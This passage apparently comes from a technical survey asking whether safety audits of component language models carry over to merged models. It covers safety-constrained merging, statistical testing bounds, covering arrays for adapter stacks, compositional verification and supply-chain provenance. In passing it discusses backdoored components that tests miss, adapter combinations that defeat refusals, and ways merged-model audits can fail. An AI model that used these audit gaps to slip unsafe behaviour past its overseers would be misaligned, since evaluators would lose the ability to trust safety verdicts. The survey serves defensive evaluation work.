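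### Merging under a safety constraint

Some methods build safety into the merge itself. Roy and colleagues describe one, SafeMERGE, that compares the direction of the task model's update in each layer with the direction of a safety-tuned model's update. If the two are similar enough, SafeMERGE keeps the task model's update for that layer. Otherwise, it uses the safety-tuned model's update.

Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which treats merging as an optimisation problem. It starts from an instruction-tuned model θ₀ and searches for a weight change δ that minimises

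$$\sum_k \lambda_k\lVert\delta-\Delta_k\rVert_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{a}\lVert P\delta\rVert_{F}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{b}\max\big(0,\;A_{min}-A(\theta_0+\delta)\big)^2$$

The first term keeps the merge close to the component updates Δₖ. It measures distance with a matrix G that gives more weight to changes that have a larger effect on the model's output probabilities. Minimising this term alone gives an ordinary weighted average. The second term penalises movement in a limited number of directions, selected by P, that most affect the model's answers to safety prompts.

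The third term applies when an alignment score A, which measures how clearly the model's internal representations of safe and unsafe behaviour separate, falls below a chosen minimum. If the starting model scores 0.90 and the minimum is 95% of that, a merge must reach 0.855. A merge that scores 0.84 falls short by 0.015, and the penalty before weighting is 0.015², or 0.000225. The constraint is soft, so the optimiser can still produce a merge below the minimum if that improves the other terms enough.

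These results are for merges based on Llama-3 8B. The last column gives the share of cases with an alignment score below the minimum. All figures are percentages except the instruction-following scores.

| Model | Toxicity rate | Instruction following | Below minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4 | 78.2 | 0 |
| Safety-tuned model | 6.1 | 74.6 | 0 |
| First task expert | 25.8 | 82.4 | 19.3 |
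| Second task expert | 24.1 | 83.1 | 17.8 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 | 27.6 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 3.2 |

Both methods clearly reduced toxicity compared with plain averaging, and AlignMerge did so without losing any ability to follow instructions. The ranking was similar in four other model families. The SafeMERGE figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, and the results have no confidence intervals. In the last column, the plain average did worse than every component, so with a 20% limit, every component would have passed and the merged model would have failed.

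Neither method guarantees that the merged model is safe. SafeMERGE relies on a similarity threshold, but a layer whose update points in a similar direction to the safety model's can still interact badly with other layers. AlignMerge violated its own minimum in 3.2% of cases. Roy and colleagues call alignment a "hard geometric invariant" in their conclusion, but their limitations section is more accurate. They acknowledge there that the method is not a full safety certificate, that the alignment score is a proxy, and that a harmful change could use directions the penalty ignores. A developer who uses either method still has to test the merged model.

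### Testing a path point by point

Without a theorem, an auditor can test models at regular intervals along the path. This supports a conclusion about the models in between only if the auditor also knows how fast the failure rate can change. Suppose that it changes by at most M per unit of coefficient, and that two neighbouring test points, a distance s apart, have failure rates p₁ and p₂. Starting from either point, the rate can climb at most at speed M, and the two limits meet at

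$$p_{max} = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2} + \frac{M s}{2}$$

With M = 2 and a spacing of 0.1, the last term is 0.1. If both neighbours fail on 5% of prompts, a model between them could fail on up to 15%. An auditor with a limit of 20% would therefore need the two neighbours' failure rates to average 10% or less. Reducing the last term to one percentage point requires a spacing of 0.01, which means testing 101 models, including the two ends. Sampling error in the measured rates adds further uncertainty.

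The number of possible merged models grows quickly with the number of components. If the coefficients can't be negative and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weighted averages of two components, 286 of four and 352,716 of twelve.

Justifying a value for M is harder. Test results can show that a value is too low, but not that it is high enough. In the Gemma sweep, the ToxiGen score rose by 28.2 points between coefficients of 0.9 and 1, so M must be at least 2.82 for that test; for Qwen, the rise was 24.7 points. The whole change might happen within a much smaller interval, which would require a larger M. In the blends of R1 and V3-0324, for example, reasoning tags appeared at a share of about 0.504. Deriving M from the weights has the same problem as finding the Lipschitz constant in the previous section.

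For a single prompt, there may be no finite M, because the answer can flip from safe to harmful at one point on the path. A grid can miss a short stretch of harmful answers between two grid points where the answers are safe. It can therefore support a claim about an average failure rate, given a credible M, but not a claim that no model on the path will answer a particular request.

A sensible auditor would add test points where neighbouring results differ most, such as between 0.9 and 1 in the Gemma sweep. A developer who plans to release only the merge at 0.85 can avoid the problem by testing that model directly.

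## How much testing does a merged model need, and can many merges share it?

Testing a merged model directly requires no theory about its parts. An auditor draws prompts from a stated source, runs the model on each one and counts the harmful answers. The number of prompts depends on how low a failure rate the auditor wants to establish, and the total amount of testing also depends on how many merges the auditor has to evaluate.

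### Testing one merge

If a model fails on a share p of the prompts from a source, the chance that n independent prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 prompts and no failures, the limit is 0.1%. One failure raises it to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%. Even a rate of 0.1% could matter in a large service, because a million such requests a day would produce 1,000 harmful answers.

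The limit applies only to prompts from the same source, so it does not cover an attacker who writes different ones. It also requires independent prompts. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each, and the model treats every wording of a scenario alike, the test has only 100 independent prompts and the limit is about 3%. A classifier that misses a fifth of harmful answers would raise the limit on the true rate from 0.1% to 0.125%.

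### One set of prompts for many recipes

An auditor can reuse the same prompts for many merge recipes, but has to allow for the greater chance that one of them passes by luck. The union bound does this. It states that the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error. For 1,000 recipes, the auditor can allow each one a 0.005% chance of a wrong conclusion, which adds up to 5%. If M recipes all pass n prompts without a failure, then with 95% confidence every one of them has a failure rate below about

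$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}$$

For 1,000 recipes and 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.33%. It holds however similar the recipes are, because the union bound doesn't require their results to be independent. A million recipes would raise the limit only to 0.56%.

The computation required rises much faster. Testing 1,000 recipes on 3,000 prompts takes three million runs, and testing a million recipes takes three billion. To bring the limit for 1,000 recipes back down to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 9,900 prompts and 9.9 million runs.

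The developer must fix the recipes before seeing any results on these prompts, or the limit no longer holds.

Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that an automated search through 1,000 candidate merges would take more than a month on one consumer graphics card. They reduce the computation about 50-fold by running each candidate on a small sample of questions and predicting its answers to the rest. The prediction assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its components' abilities, with no term for interactions between them. The researchers acknowledge that interference between components suggests otherwise, but defend the assumption because their search only needs to find merges that improve. A safety auditor needs to find merges that got worse, so the method could help decide which merges to test first but couldn't replace the tests.

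Another possible shortcut is to check the weights for signs that a merge will perform badly. *TwistedMerge* (Gong and Xu, 2026) examined the mappings that match up the internal units of different models. Mapping model A to B, B to C and C back to A should return every unit to its starting position, and any mismatch suggests that the three models don't fit together, even if each pair does. Across 120 collections of models, the size of this mismatch did not predict which merges would perform badly. Measurements on validation examples, which developers set aside for comparing candidates, predicted this better.

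### Choosing a recipe after the test

Developers usually want the most useful recipe among those that pass, and *Learn then Test* (2021) lets them choose it without invalidating the result. For each candidate recipe, the method assumes that the failure rate is above the allowed limit and calculates how surprising the test results would be if that were true. A recipe passes only if its results are surprising enough after a correction for the number of candidates.

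With a 1% limit on the failure rate, 3,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a single recipe fixed in advance can have up to 20 failures and still pass. If the developer instead tests 11 coefficients, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the simplest correction for multiple testing allows each only 16. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that the guarantee still holds if the user chooses among the passing settings by a second criterion, such as accuracy. The developer could, for example, release the passing merge that answers medical questions best.

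A weaker kind of guarantee covers only the examples that the developer used to choose the model. In *HR-Merge*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a correction to an existing merge and select the correction's strength on validation data. Zero is among the permitted strengths, so the chosen model can't score worse than the original merge on that data. They prove this for any criterion calculated from the task scores, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new examples.

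The criterion also matters. Huang and colleagues used average accuracy relative to that of the separate component models. When they merged six language adapters, the correction raised this average on the test data from 93.3% to 94.3%, but two of the six tasks lost about 0.6 points each. A developer who cares about the worst task, or about refusals, needs a criterion that includes them.

### Certificates for learned coefficients

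When examples are scarce, a developer may have to use the same ones to choose the coefficients and to estimate the merged model's error. Such an estimate is usually too optimistic. Kim and colleagues correct for this with PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results that limit how much a learning method can have overfitted its examples. The simpler of their two bounds holds with confidence 1 − δ:

$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

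P is a distribution over merging coefficients that the developer chooses before seeing the n examples, and Q is the distribution after learning from them. L̂(Q) is the average error on those n examples, and L(Q) is the average error on new examples from the same source. The KL term measures how far learning has moved the distribution from P.

Kim and colleagues gave every coefficient a variance of 0.05 in both distributions, so moving one coefficient by 0.3 adds 0.9 to the KL term. For 100 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is then 0.21, so the certified error is 21 percentage points above the error on the examples. If 196 coefficients each move by 0.3, the KL term is 176 and the square root is 0.96, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

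The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the gap is the same for a model with 88 million weights as for one with 7 billion, as long as the coefficients move equally far.

In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues merged seven fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model with about 88 million weights. They used 100 labelled images from an eighth task and left out the model trained on that task. The table shows their results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They calculated the certified errors with the tighter of their two bounds. All errors are percentages.

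| Method | Learned coefficients | Error on the 100 images | Error on the test set | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for the averaged update | 1 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| One coefficient per model | 7 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| One coefficient per model and layer, ordinary training | 196 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 100 |
| The same, trained to minimise the bound | 196 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 53.2 |
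| The same, with a prior learned from half the images | 196 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 30.9 |

The first two methods were also trained to minimise the bound. With ordinary training, the layer-by-layer method had the lowest test error, but its certificate was vacuous because the bound was at least 100%. Training it to minimise the bound kept the coefficients close to their starting values, which produced a non-vacuous certificate but tripled the test error. Using half the images to choose a better starting distribution and the other half to calculate the bound solved both problems for MNIST. This was less effective for traffic signs, where the certified error was still 86.1%.

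Fresh examples would give a tighter bound. If the single-coefficient merge made 24 errors on 100 new images, the ordinary 95% upper limit on its error rate would be about 32%, compared with the certified 48.1%. The PAC-Bayes bound is mainly useful when the developer can't spare examples for a separate test. Kim and colleagues found that it becomes much tighter with more data and comes within 5 percentage points of the training error with a few thousand examples.

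They also merged the language model Mistral-7B with three of its fine-tuned versions, using 100 examples from each task in BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The certified error was 100% for 10 of the 27 tasks. The lowest was 35.7%, on a task about the order of adjectives, where the test error was 23.9%. On a task that asks whether an argument is valid, the test error was 43.3%, but the certified error was 67.8%, which is worse than guessing.

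Kim and colleagues also give a version of their certificate for a single fixed merge, without the random coefficients of the main one. The developer lists M possible settings before seeing the examples, then chooses one. If all the settings start out equally likely, the KL term becomes ln M, the same logarithmic term as in the union bound. With 100 settings, the KL term is 4.6 and the simpler formula adds about 25 percentage points to the error on the examples.

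Either version certifies the merged model's error on new examples of the task without using the component audits. The formula would give the same limit if nobody had audited the components, or if one of them contained a backdoor that the examples didn't trigger.

An auditor could count harmful answers instead of classification errors, but 100 prompts would be far too few. If one coefficient moved by 0.3 and the test found no failures, the auditor would need about 13,400 prompts to certify a failure rate below 0.1%, even with the tighter bound. Testing the finished merge on new prompts would take 3,000.

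### How many combinations are there?

Whether an auditor can test every combination depends on how freely users can choose. A library of 10,000 adapters contains

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

pairs, before counting larger stacks or different strengths. Testing each pair on 3,000 prompts would take about 150 billion runs. If they all passed, the union bound would limit every pair's failure rate to 0.69%. The same 3,000 prompts would therefore be enough for a useful result, but running them on every pair would be impractical.

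Testing a random sample of pairs requires far fewer tests, but it only bounds the overall failure rate. As with the ordinary merges discussed earlier, 299 passes with no failures would put that rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Nearly 500,000 pairs could still fail, and a user would learn little about the particular pair they want to load.

An operator can avoid the problem by restricting what users can load. If users can load up to three adapters at once from an approved list of 20, there are 1,350 possible combinations: 20 single adapters, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Testing each combination on 3,000 prompts takes about four million runs. If no run fails, this puts an upper bound of 0.34% on every combination's failure rate.

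The operator must also restrict the adapters' strengths. Allowing three strengths for each adapter would raise the number of configurations from 1,350 to 32,550. Changing the list also requires more testing, but not a complete repeat. Updating one of the 20 adapters affects the 191 sets that contain it, and adding a 21st creates 211 new sets.

### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem when a program has too many settings to test in every combination. In combinatorial interaction testing, they choose a small number of configurations that together include every combination of values for any few settings. The table of these configurations is called a covering array. In a pairwise array for adapters that are either on or off, every pair must appear in all four states: both on, only the first on, only the second on, and both off.

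Five stacks are enough for four adapters:

| Stack | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | on | off |
| 5 | off | off | off | on |

For A and B, stack 1 has both on, stack 2 has only A, stack 3 has only B, and stacks 4 and 5 have neither. The five stacks also cover all four on/off combinations of every other pair. Testing every combination of all four adapters would take 16 stacks.

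The savings grow quickly with the number of adapters. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, restate a theorem that m rows can cover at most

$$\binom{m-1}{\lfloor m/2\rfloor-1}$$

on/off settings pairwise, and that an array of this size always exists when m is at least 4. Seven rows can cover 15 adapters and eight can cover 35, so a list of 20 adapters needs eight stacks. For 10,000 adapters, 17 stacks are enough.

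The method works well in software because most failures depend on only a few conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this from 1999 to 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most failures each depended on one or two conditions, and nearly all depended on no more than six. For example, a fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2.

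The proportions vary between programs. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused about 40% of failures in a web server, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Other studies the article cites estimated that pairwise testing could find from 50% to 97% of faults. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions for strong assurance, but says even this can't guarantee finding every defect.

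### Why the savings may not carry over to adapters

A covering array finds a faulty pair only if the fault still shows when other settings change. Adapters may not meet this condition, because a third adapter can hide a failure that two others cause together.

For example, the four adapters in the table might be used with a base model that has a margin of 10. A and B each lower the margin by 2, and loading both lowers it by a further 8. C is a safety adapter that raises the margin by 5, and D has no effect. All five stacks in the array pass, with margins of 3, 8, 8, 15 and 10. But if a user loads only A and B, the margin is 10 − 2 − 2 − 8 = −2, and the model fails. The array includes A and B together only in the first stack, where C raises the margin enough for the model to pass.

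The way image generators combine adapters makes this kind of masking plausible. *LoRAtorio* (2025) warns that treating all the adapters in a stack alike can favour those with stronger effects on the network. The paper also reports that an adapter trained to memorise one image moved the model's output two to three times as far from the base model's as any normal adapter did. A strong adapter like this could hide the effects of weaker ones.

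Restrictions on what users can load can cause another kind of masking, which *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) defines for cases where one condition never appears in a valid test without another. For example, if a platform always loads a safety adapter with its medical adapter, no permitted stack can show what the medical adapter does alone. This doesn't matter for users who follow the rule, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to find, and the test results don't apply to anyone who downloads the medical adapter separately.

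The most efficient arrays also include stacks that nobody would want. One standard 17-stack design for 10,000 adapters loads all of them in the first stack and an average of 4,375 in each of the others. If the updates are all the same size and at right angles to each other, 4,375 of them move the weights 66 times as far as one. The model would probably produce nonsense, which would pass a test that counts harmful answers.

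Updates can interfere substantially even when far fewer are merged. Huang and colleagues merged CLIP models for eight image tasks, then restored a tenth of what the merge had removed from one task's update. That task's accuracy always improved, but accuracy on the other tasks fell in all 56 cases, by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

Limiting the size of the stacks avoids this problem but removes most of the savings. With 20 adapters and at most three per stack, each stack tests an adapter with at most two others, so each adapter must appear in at least 10 stacks to be tested with all 19 others. That makes at least 200 places across all the stacks, so covering every pair takes at least 67 stacks. Covering every set of three takes 1,140 stacks, because each stack contains only one such set.

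Pairwise testing might be enough if failures rarely required three adapters. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies combinatorial testing to altered inputs for neural networks, calls this an assumption of the method. There is no comparable evidence for adapters, and failures that require three are easy to imagine. Adapters can use up a shared margin, as in the earlier linear example. If three adapters each lower a margin of 10 by 4, every pair passes with 2 left, but all three together fail at −2.

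No published study appears to have tested covering arrays on adapter stacks. The closest work varies a model's inputs. *M³-Test* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images by changing the image and the question together. It runs the complete set of combinations, then checks which failures a smaller set would have missed. It judges tests by the failures they find, because earlier research showed that covering more of a network's internal states doesn't necessarily reveal more defects.

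The same design would work for an approved list of 20 adapters. Researchers could test all 1,350 sets and count how many of the failing sets a suite of about 67 stacks would have revealed. They would need to repeat this with several lists, including some with strong safety adapters, which are the most likely to hide failures in other combinations. Until someone does this, an operator who needs a verdict on every permitted set should test all of them.

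## When do proofs about parts carry over to a whole in verified software?

Software engineers can sometimes prove that a whole system is safe using only proofs about its parts, without testing every combination. Each proof states what the part requires of its surroundings, a condition that an ordinary audit of a component model leaves out. Abadi and Lamport (1994) explain in *Open Systems in TLA* that no system will behave as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, so a useful claim about a part must also specify its environment.

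### Guarantees that depend on each other

The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that each part meets its guarantee as long as its surroundings meet theirs. For example, suppose that two controllers update once a second, and each uses the other's latest output:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 4, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t - 1$$

Each controller is guaranteed to output a value between −10 and 10 if the other's output is also in that range. Both guarantees hold because the next x lies between −1 and 9 when y is in range, and the next y lies between −9 and 7 when x is in range.

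The two proofs rely on each other, and such circular arguments can fail. Suppose each part instead copies its input with no delay, so that x = y and y = x. Each part still meets its guarantee, because an input in range produces an output in range. But x = y = 1,000 also satisfies both equations, and neither guarantee rules it out, because each assumes an input in range and 1,000 is out of range.

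The delay in the first example solves the problem by allowing a proof by induction over time:

1. Both outputs start in range.
2. If both are in range at one step, both are in range at the next, because each new output depends only on the other's previous output.
3. Both outputs are therefore in range at every step.

If an output ever left the range, there would be a first step at which this happened, and the two proofs rule that out. This argument works for claims that something bad never happens, but not for claims that something good eventually happens. Suppose each of two programs is guaranteed to eventually send a message if the other does. Both can stay silent forever without violating either guarantee. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) warns that such circular reasoning is potentially unsound and recommends a rule by McMillan, which Rushby had checked with a theorem prover.

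### Programs that share memory

Programs that write to the same memory are a closer parallel to merging, because each can disrupt the other directly. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) addresses this by adding two conditions to each program's specification. The rely-condition describes the changes other programs may make while this one runs. The guarantee-condition limits the changes this program makes.

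One of Jones's examples is a search for the first entry in a list that passes some test. Several tasks search different parts of the list and share a variable t, the lowest passing position found so far. Each task relies on its part of the list staying the same and on t never rising. It guarantees to change t only to a lower position whose entry passes the test. The tasks can run together if each one's guarantee implies what the others rely on. Jones proves by induction that t is always either its starting value, one past the end of the list, or the position of an entry that passes.

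The guarantee is easy to break by accident. Suppose a list has eight entries, and only the fourth and seventh pass. Two tasks both read t = 9 and decide to lower it. If one writes 4 and the other then writes 7, t has risen and the search returns the wrong answer. One of Jones's finished programs avoids this by giving t to a separate task, which compares the old and new values before accepting a change.

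A later step in the same example shows that a guarantee can omit something important. Jones replaces t with two variables, one for the task searching even positions and one for the task searching odd positions, and treats the smaller value as t. The even task now relies on no other task changing its variable, which the old guarantee that t never rises doesn't ensure. If the even and odd variables change from 8 and 5 to 6 and 5, t is still 5, but the even task's variable has changed. Jones therefore had to prove again that the tasks could coexist. MergeLock exploited a similar gap by changing the weights on which merging depended while preserving the model's outputs.

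Jones contrasts this approach with an earlier one, in which programmers prove each finished program correct and then check whether the proofs interfere. He considers the earlier method unsuitable for large projects because a failure in the final check could undo all the work before it. People who merge audited models and then test the result face the same risk.

### Contracts and interchangeable parts

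*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives a general theory that covers many such methods. It defines a contract as a set of environments in which a component may operate and a set of implementations that count as correct. For the first controller above, the permitted environments keep y between −10 and 10, and the correct implementations keep x in the same range in any such environment.

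Contracts allow one part to be replaced without re-examining the others. A supplier could replace the first controller with one that tolerates inputs from −12 to 12 and keeps its output between −9 and 9, and nobody would have to re-examine the second. More generally, if each part correctly implements its subcontract, the composed system correctly implements the contract for the whole. This would solve the previous section's problem of having too many combinations to check. If a library of 10,000 adapters shared a contract that someone had proved to compose, 10,000 proofs, one per adapter, would cover all 50 million pairs.

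A contract is reliable only if its assumptions cover the conditions in which the component will be used. Benveniste and colleagues report that manufacturers and suppliers often have problems because a specification omits some of these conditions, including possible interference through shared resources. Spera distinguishes the theorem about unsafe combinations of agents from assume-guarantee reasoning because neither agent violates its guarantee. However, a contract could prevent the failure by prohibiting environments that supply the missing capability.

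### A theorem about connecting safe systems

Barbanera, de'Liguoro and Hennicker (2018), in *Global Types for Open Systems*, prove that if two systems are safe and have compatible interfaces, the system formed by connecting them is also safe. Transferring audit verdicts from component models to a combined model would need a theorem of this kind.

Each system is a group of machines with a finite number of states, which send each other messages through queues. The system is safe if it can never reach any of these situations:

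- **Deadlock:** every queue is empty and every machine is waiting for a message.
- **Orphan message:** every machine has finished, but a queue still contains a message.
- **Unspecified reception:** a machine is waiting for a message, but every queue it could read from begins with a message it can't accept.

One machine in each system serves as an interface and models how the outside world may behave. To connect the systems, the developer replaces both interface machines with gateways that forward messages between them. The interfaces are compatible if they meet three conditions:

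- Any sequence of messages possible for one is possible for the other, with sending and receiving reversed.
- Neither has a state in which it could either send or receive.
- In any state, the message sent or received determines the next state.

In the paper's example, one system takes a text, tries to post it on a social network and replies "ok" or "fail". Its interface machine sends a text and waits for either reply. The other system writes texts, and its interface machine receives one and then sends "ok" or "fail". The two interfaces mirror each other, so the theorem applies. If the posting system could also reply "later", the writing system might get stuck with a message it couldn't accept.

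The proof for deadlock works backwards from a supposed failure:

1. Suppose that the connected system reaches a deadlock. The queues between the gateways are empty, so both gateways have handled the same sequence of messages.
2. Because the interfaces mirror each other, one gateway must be waiting for the other, which must be waiting for a message from its own system.
3. In that second gateway's system, every machine is therefore waiting and every queue is empty. The original interface machine would have been waiting at this point too.
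4. The system could have reached this state before anyone connected it, so it was not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

Similar arguments rule out the other two failures. Barbanera and colleagues note that the result can fail without the second or third compatibility condition. The theorem applies to connecting two systems at a time, so applying it repeatedly covers any number of systems joined in a tree, but not in a loop.

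The theorem shows that if the parts pass, the whole does too, but it covers only communication failures. The posting system would still count as safe under this definition if it published threats. Proving that one property carries over from the parts to the whole doesn't show that another does.

### Which properties compose

Some guarantees compose by adding up. An analysis of personal data is differentially private with a loss of ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If two analyses of the same records have losses of 1 and 2, the probability of any pair of results changes by a factor of at most

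$$e^1 \times e^2 = e^3$$

so their combined loss is at most 3. This holds even if the second analyst chooses the analysis after seeing the first result. But a pass doesn't transfer. With a limit of 2, both analyses would pass and the pair could fail. As with the margins in the linear example earlier, an auditor needs the numbers, because the verdicts are not enough.

Other properties can fail completely when secure systems are connected. Non-interference means, roughly, that what the public observes reveals nothing about secret inputs. Consider two devices that exchange private messages:

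- Device A receives n secret messages from a user and sends r private messages to device B.
- Device B sends q private messages to device A.
- Each device then publishes whether the total number of private and secret messages it has handled is odd or even.

The devices choose r and q at random, with odd and even equally likely. Each device is secure on its own because its random number makes its published answer as unpredictable as a coin toss, whatever messages it receives. When they are connected, A's total is n + r + q and B's is r + q. If n = 3, r = 4 and q = 5, A publishes "even" for 12 and B publishes "odd" for 9. Since the answers differ, anyone can deduce that n is odd.

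The leak depends on feedback. If B sent its messages somewhere else, A's total would be only n + r, and q would still hide n from anyone who compared the two answers. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, prove that non-interference composes when there is no feedback. They also give a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves non-interference.

Another solution is to require a stronger property of each part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness and shows that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system. According to *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-threaded Programs*, the motive for restrictiveness was that an earlier secrecy property, nondeducibility, was not always preserved when systems were connected.

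Roughly, restrictiveness requires that no secret message, at any step, can change what the public might observe from then on. Device A fails because, once it has sent its last private message, one more secret message from the user reverses the answer it will publish. Since the requirement applies at every step and for any messages from neighbouring systems, an induction like the one for the controllers can extend it to the whole. But it also excludes some systems, such as device A, that are secure on their own.

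### From proof to certification

A proof that parts work together under normal conditions doesn't show that a product is safe to use. Rushby distinguishes verification, which shows that things work correctly, from certification, which must also show that they can't go badly wrong when other things are failing.

Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, they interact with the rest of the aircraft by carrying its weight and giving off heat after take-off. But a disintegrating tyre can puncture the fuel tanks in the wings, and a description of the normal interfaces would not include this hazard. The same tyre might pose no such danger on another aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, and proposes a narrower version for programs that share computers on one aircraft.

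The proposal starts with partitioning, which means the shared computing system must prevent a failed program from altering another program's private data or blocking that program's access to sensors. This protection has to come from outside the programs, because a failed program can't be relied on to stay within any limits.

Each program then needs guarantees for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A program that controls an aircraft's thrust reverser might normally use data from the engine controller. It should also check that the data are recent and intact, and do something safe if they aren't.

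Rushby assigns normal guarantees to level 0 and weaker ones to higher levels, and grades internal faults in the same way. If a program has faults at level i and all its neighbours deliver level i or better, it must also deliver level i or better. For example, a level 1 fault in the engine controller might reduce the thrust reverser to its level 1 guarantee, but that weaker guarantee must not then push the engine controller down to level 2. Without this rule, one failure could set off a chain of others.

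### Does merging meet the conditions?

All these methods need a defined interface, parts that affect each other only through it, and a property proved to compose. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* adds that there must be no other path between the parts, even when one is faulty or malicious.

Merged models have no such interface between their components. Averaging produces a single set of matrices in which each number mixes contributions from several components. The finished model still has an interface with its users. Systems that keep models separate and combine only their outputs do have interfaces between components.

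Merging also has no partitioning, since any component can change any layer and none has private weights. Restricting adapters to different layers wouldn't isolate them, because later layers process whatever earlier layers produce. The orthogonal masks described earlier have the same weakness.

Nobody has proved that a merged model will refuse dangerous requests whenever each of its components does. Ding's pairs of adapters are a counterexample, so a proof would have to assume a stronger property of each component, much as McCullough replaced a secrecy property that didn't carry over to combined systems with one that did.

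A defender of modular audits could reply that an adapter in a stack does have an interface. It receives the numbers that enter a layer and adds something to the numbers that leave it. This is true, and it makes an adapter contract possible in principle. Such a contract would have to specify:

- the exact base model and the permitted strengths of the adapter
- the inputs it covers, such as a defined set of dangerous requests
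- how many other adapters may be present, and how much each may change the output of each layer
- a limit on the adapter's own changes, which must hold for any numbers that the permitted neighbours could feed into it, including numbers that never occurred in its own audit
- for a safety adapter, a refusal margin large enough to absorb all the changes its neighbours may make
- what the system does if a neighbour exceeds its limit

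An auditor could then follow the changes through the network. Suppose that two adapters each change a layer's output by at most 0.1, and that each layer can at most double any difference that enters it. The stacked model's outputs can differ from the base model's by up to 0.2 after one layer, 0.6 after two and 1.4 after three. After 32 layers, the limit is about 860 million. This limit is valid but too large to be useful, like the proven Lipschitz constants discussed earlier. A useful contract would need much tighter limits on how layers amplify changes, and the argument would have to cover every token of the answer.

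The region certificate described earlier, which is the only part still missing, would support a much simpler contract in which each developer guarantees only a limit on their adapter's norm. These guarantees wouldn't be circular, because an adapter's norm doesn't depend on the other adapters.

A contract is easier to write for a whole network than for an adapter inside one. For example, a braking program could rely on a contract that a network estimating distances from camera images is never off by more than half a metre in daylight. Proving this would be hard, but it would be clear what had to be proved. Nobody appears to have published a comparable contract for adapters that share a base model.

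## How are reused parts approved in software supply chains and safety-critical engineering?

Software companies, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers routinely reuse parts, usually without proof that the parts will work together. They rely on records of where a part came from, tests of how it behaves, and rules about how much of that evidence a new product can reuse. Where safety is at stake, the rules still require someone to assess the finished product.

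### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a program. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in 13 other countries, calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single bit almost certainly changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the user has exactly the file an auditor examined, but it doesn't show what the file does.

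A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a product's components, is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component, because users can then search their SBOMs for that component. This works well for ordinary software, where the product still contains the flawed code. With a merged model, a flaw in one component is a good reason to test the merged model again, but averaging may have weakened the flaw or changed how it appears.

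The list also has to describe how the parts relate to the product. CISA records that one component includes another and needs it to run. An averaged model doesn't include its components in this sense, since it will still work if its owner deletes all their files. Guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) suit models better. They allow an entry for software that is largely derived from something else, and they call for a model's lineage, with fine-tuning and distillation (training one model to imitate another) as examples. They also allow the list to include several producers for one model, whereas CISA asks for a single producer per component.

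The lineage entry would have to include the full merge recipe, because different blends of R1 and V3-0324 would list the same component names.

### Signed build records

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for recording how software was built. The record, known as provenance, identifies who ran the build, what process they used and what went into it. At level 1 the record only has to exist, and anyone could forge it. At level 2 a hosted build platform signs it, which exposes later tampering. Level 3 adds protection during the build by preventing builds from influencing each other and keeping the signing key away from steps that users control. Attackers exploited this kind of weakness at the software company SolarWinds by taking over the build platform and inserting malicious code into every build.

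A build record for a merged model would contain the merge recipe and identify each component file by its hash. Anyone trying to reproduce the merged file exactly would also need a setup that rounds numbers the same way and, if the method deletes some changes at random, the random seed.

One of SLSA's aims looks like verdict transfer. Reviewers examine source code, but users run the program compiled from it, and a trustworthy build record makes it reasonable to apply the review to the program. This works because a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the code. Merging isn't supposed to preserve any component's behaviour, and developers usually merge models to get one that behaves differently from each of them. A perfect build record would therefore prove which models went into the merge, but it wouldn't make their audits apply to the merged model.

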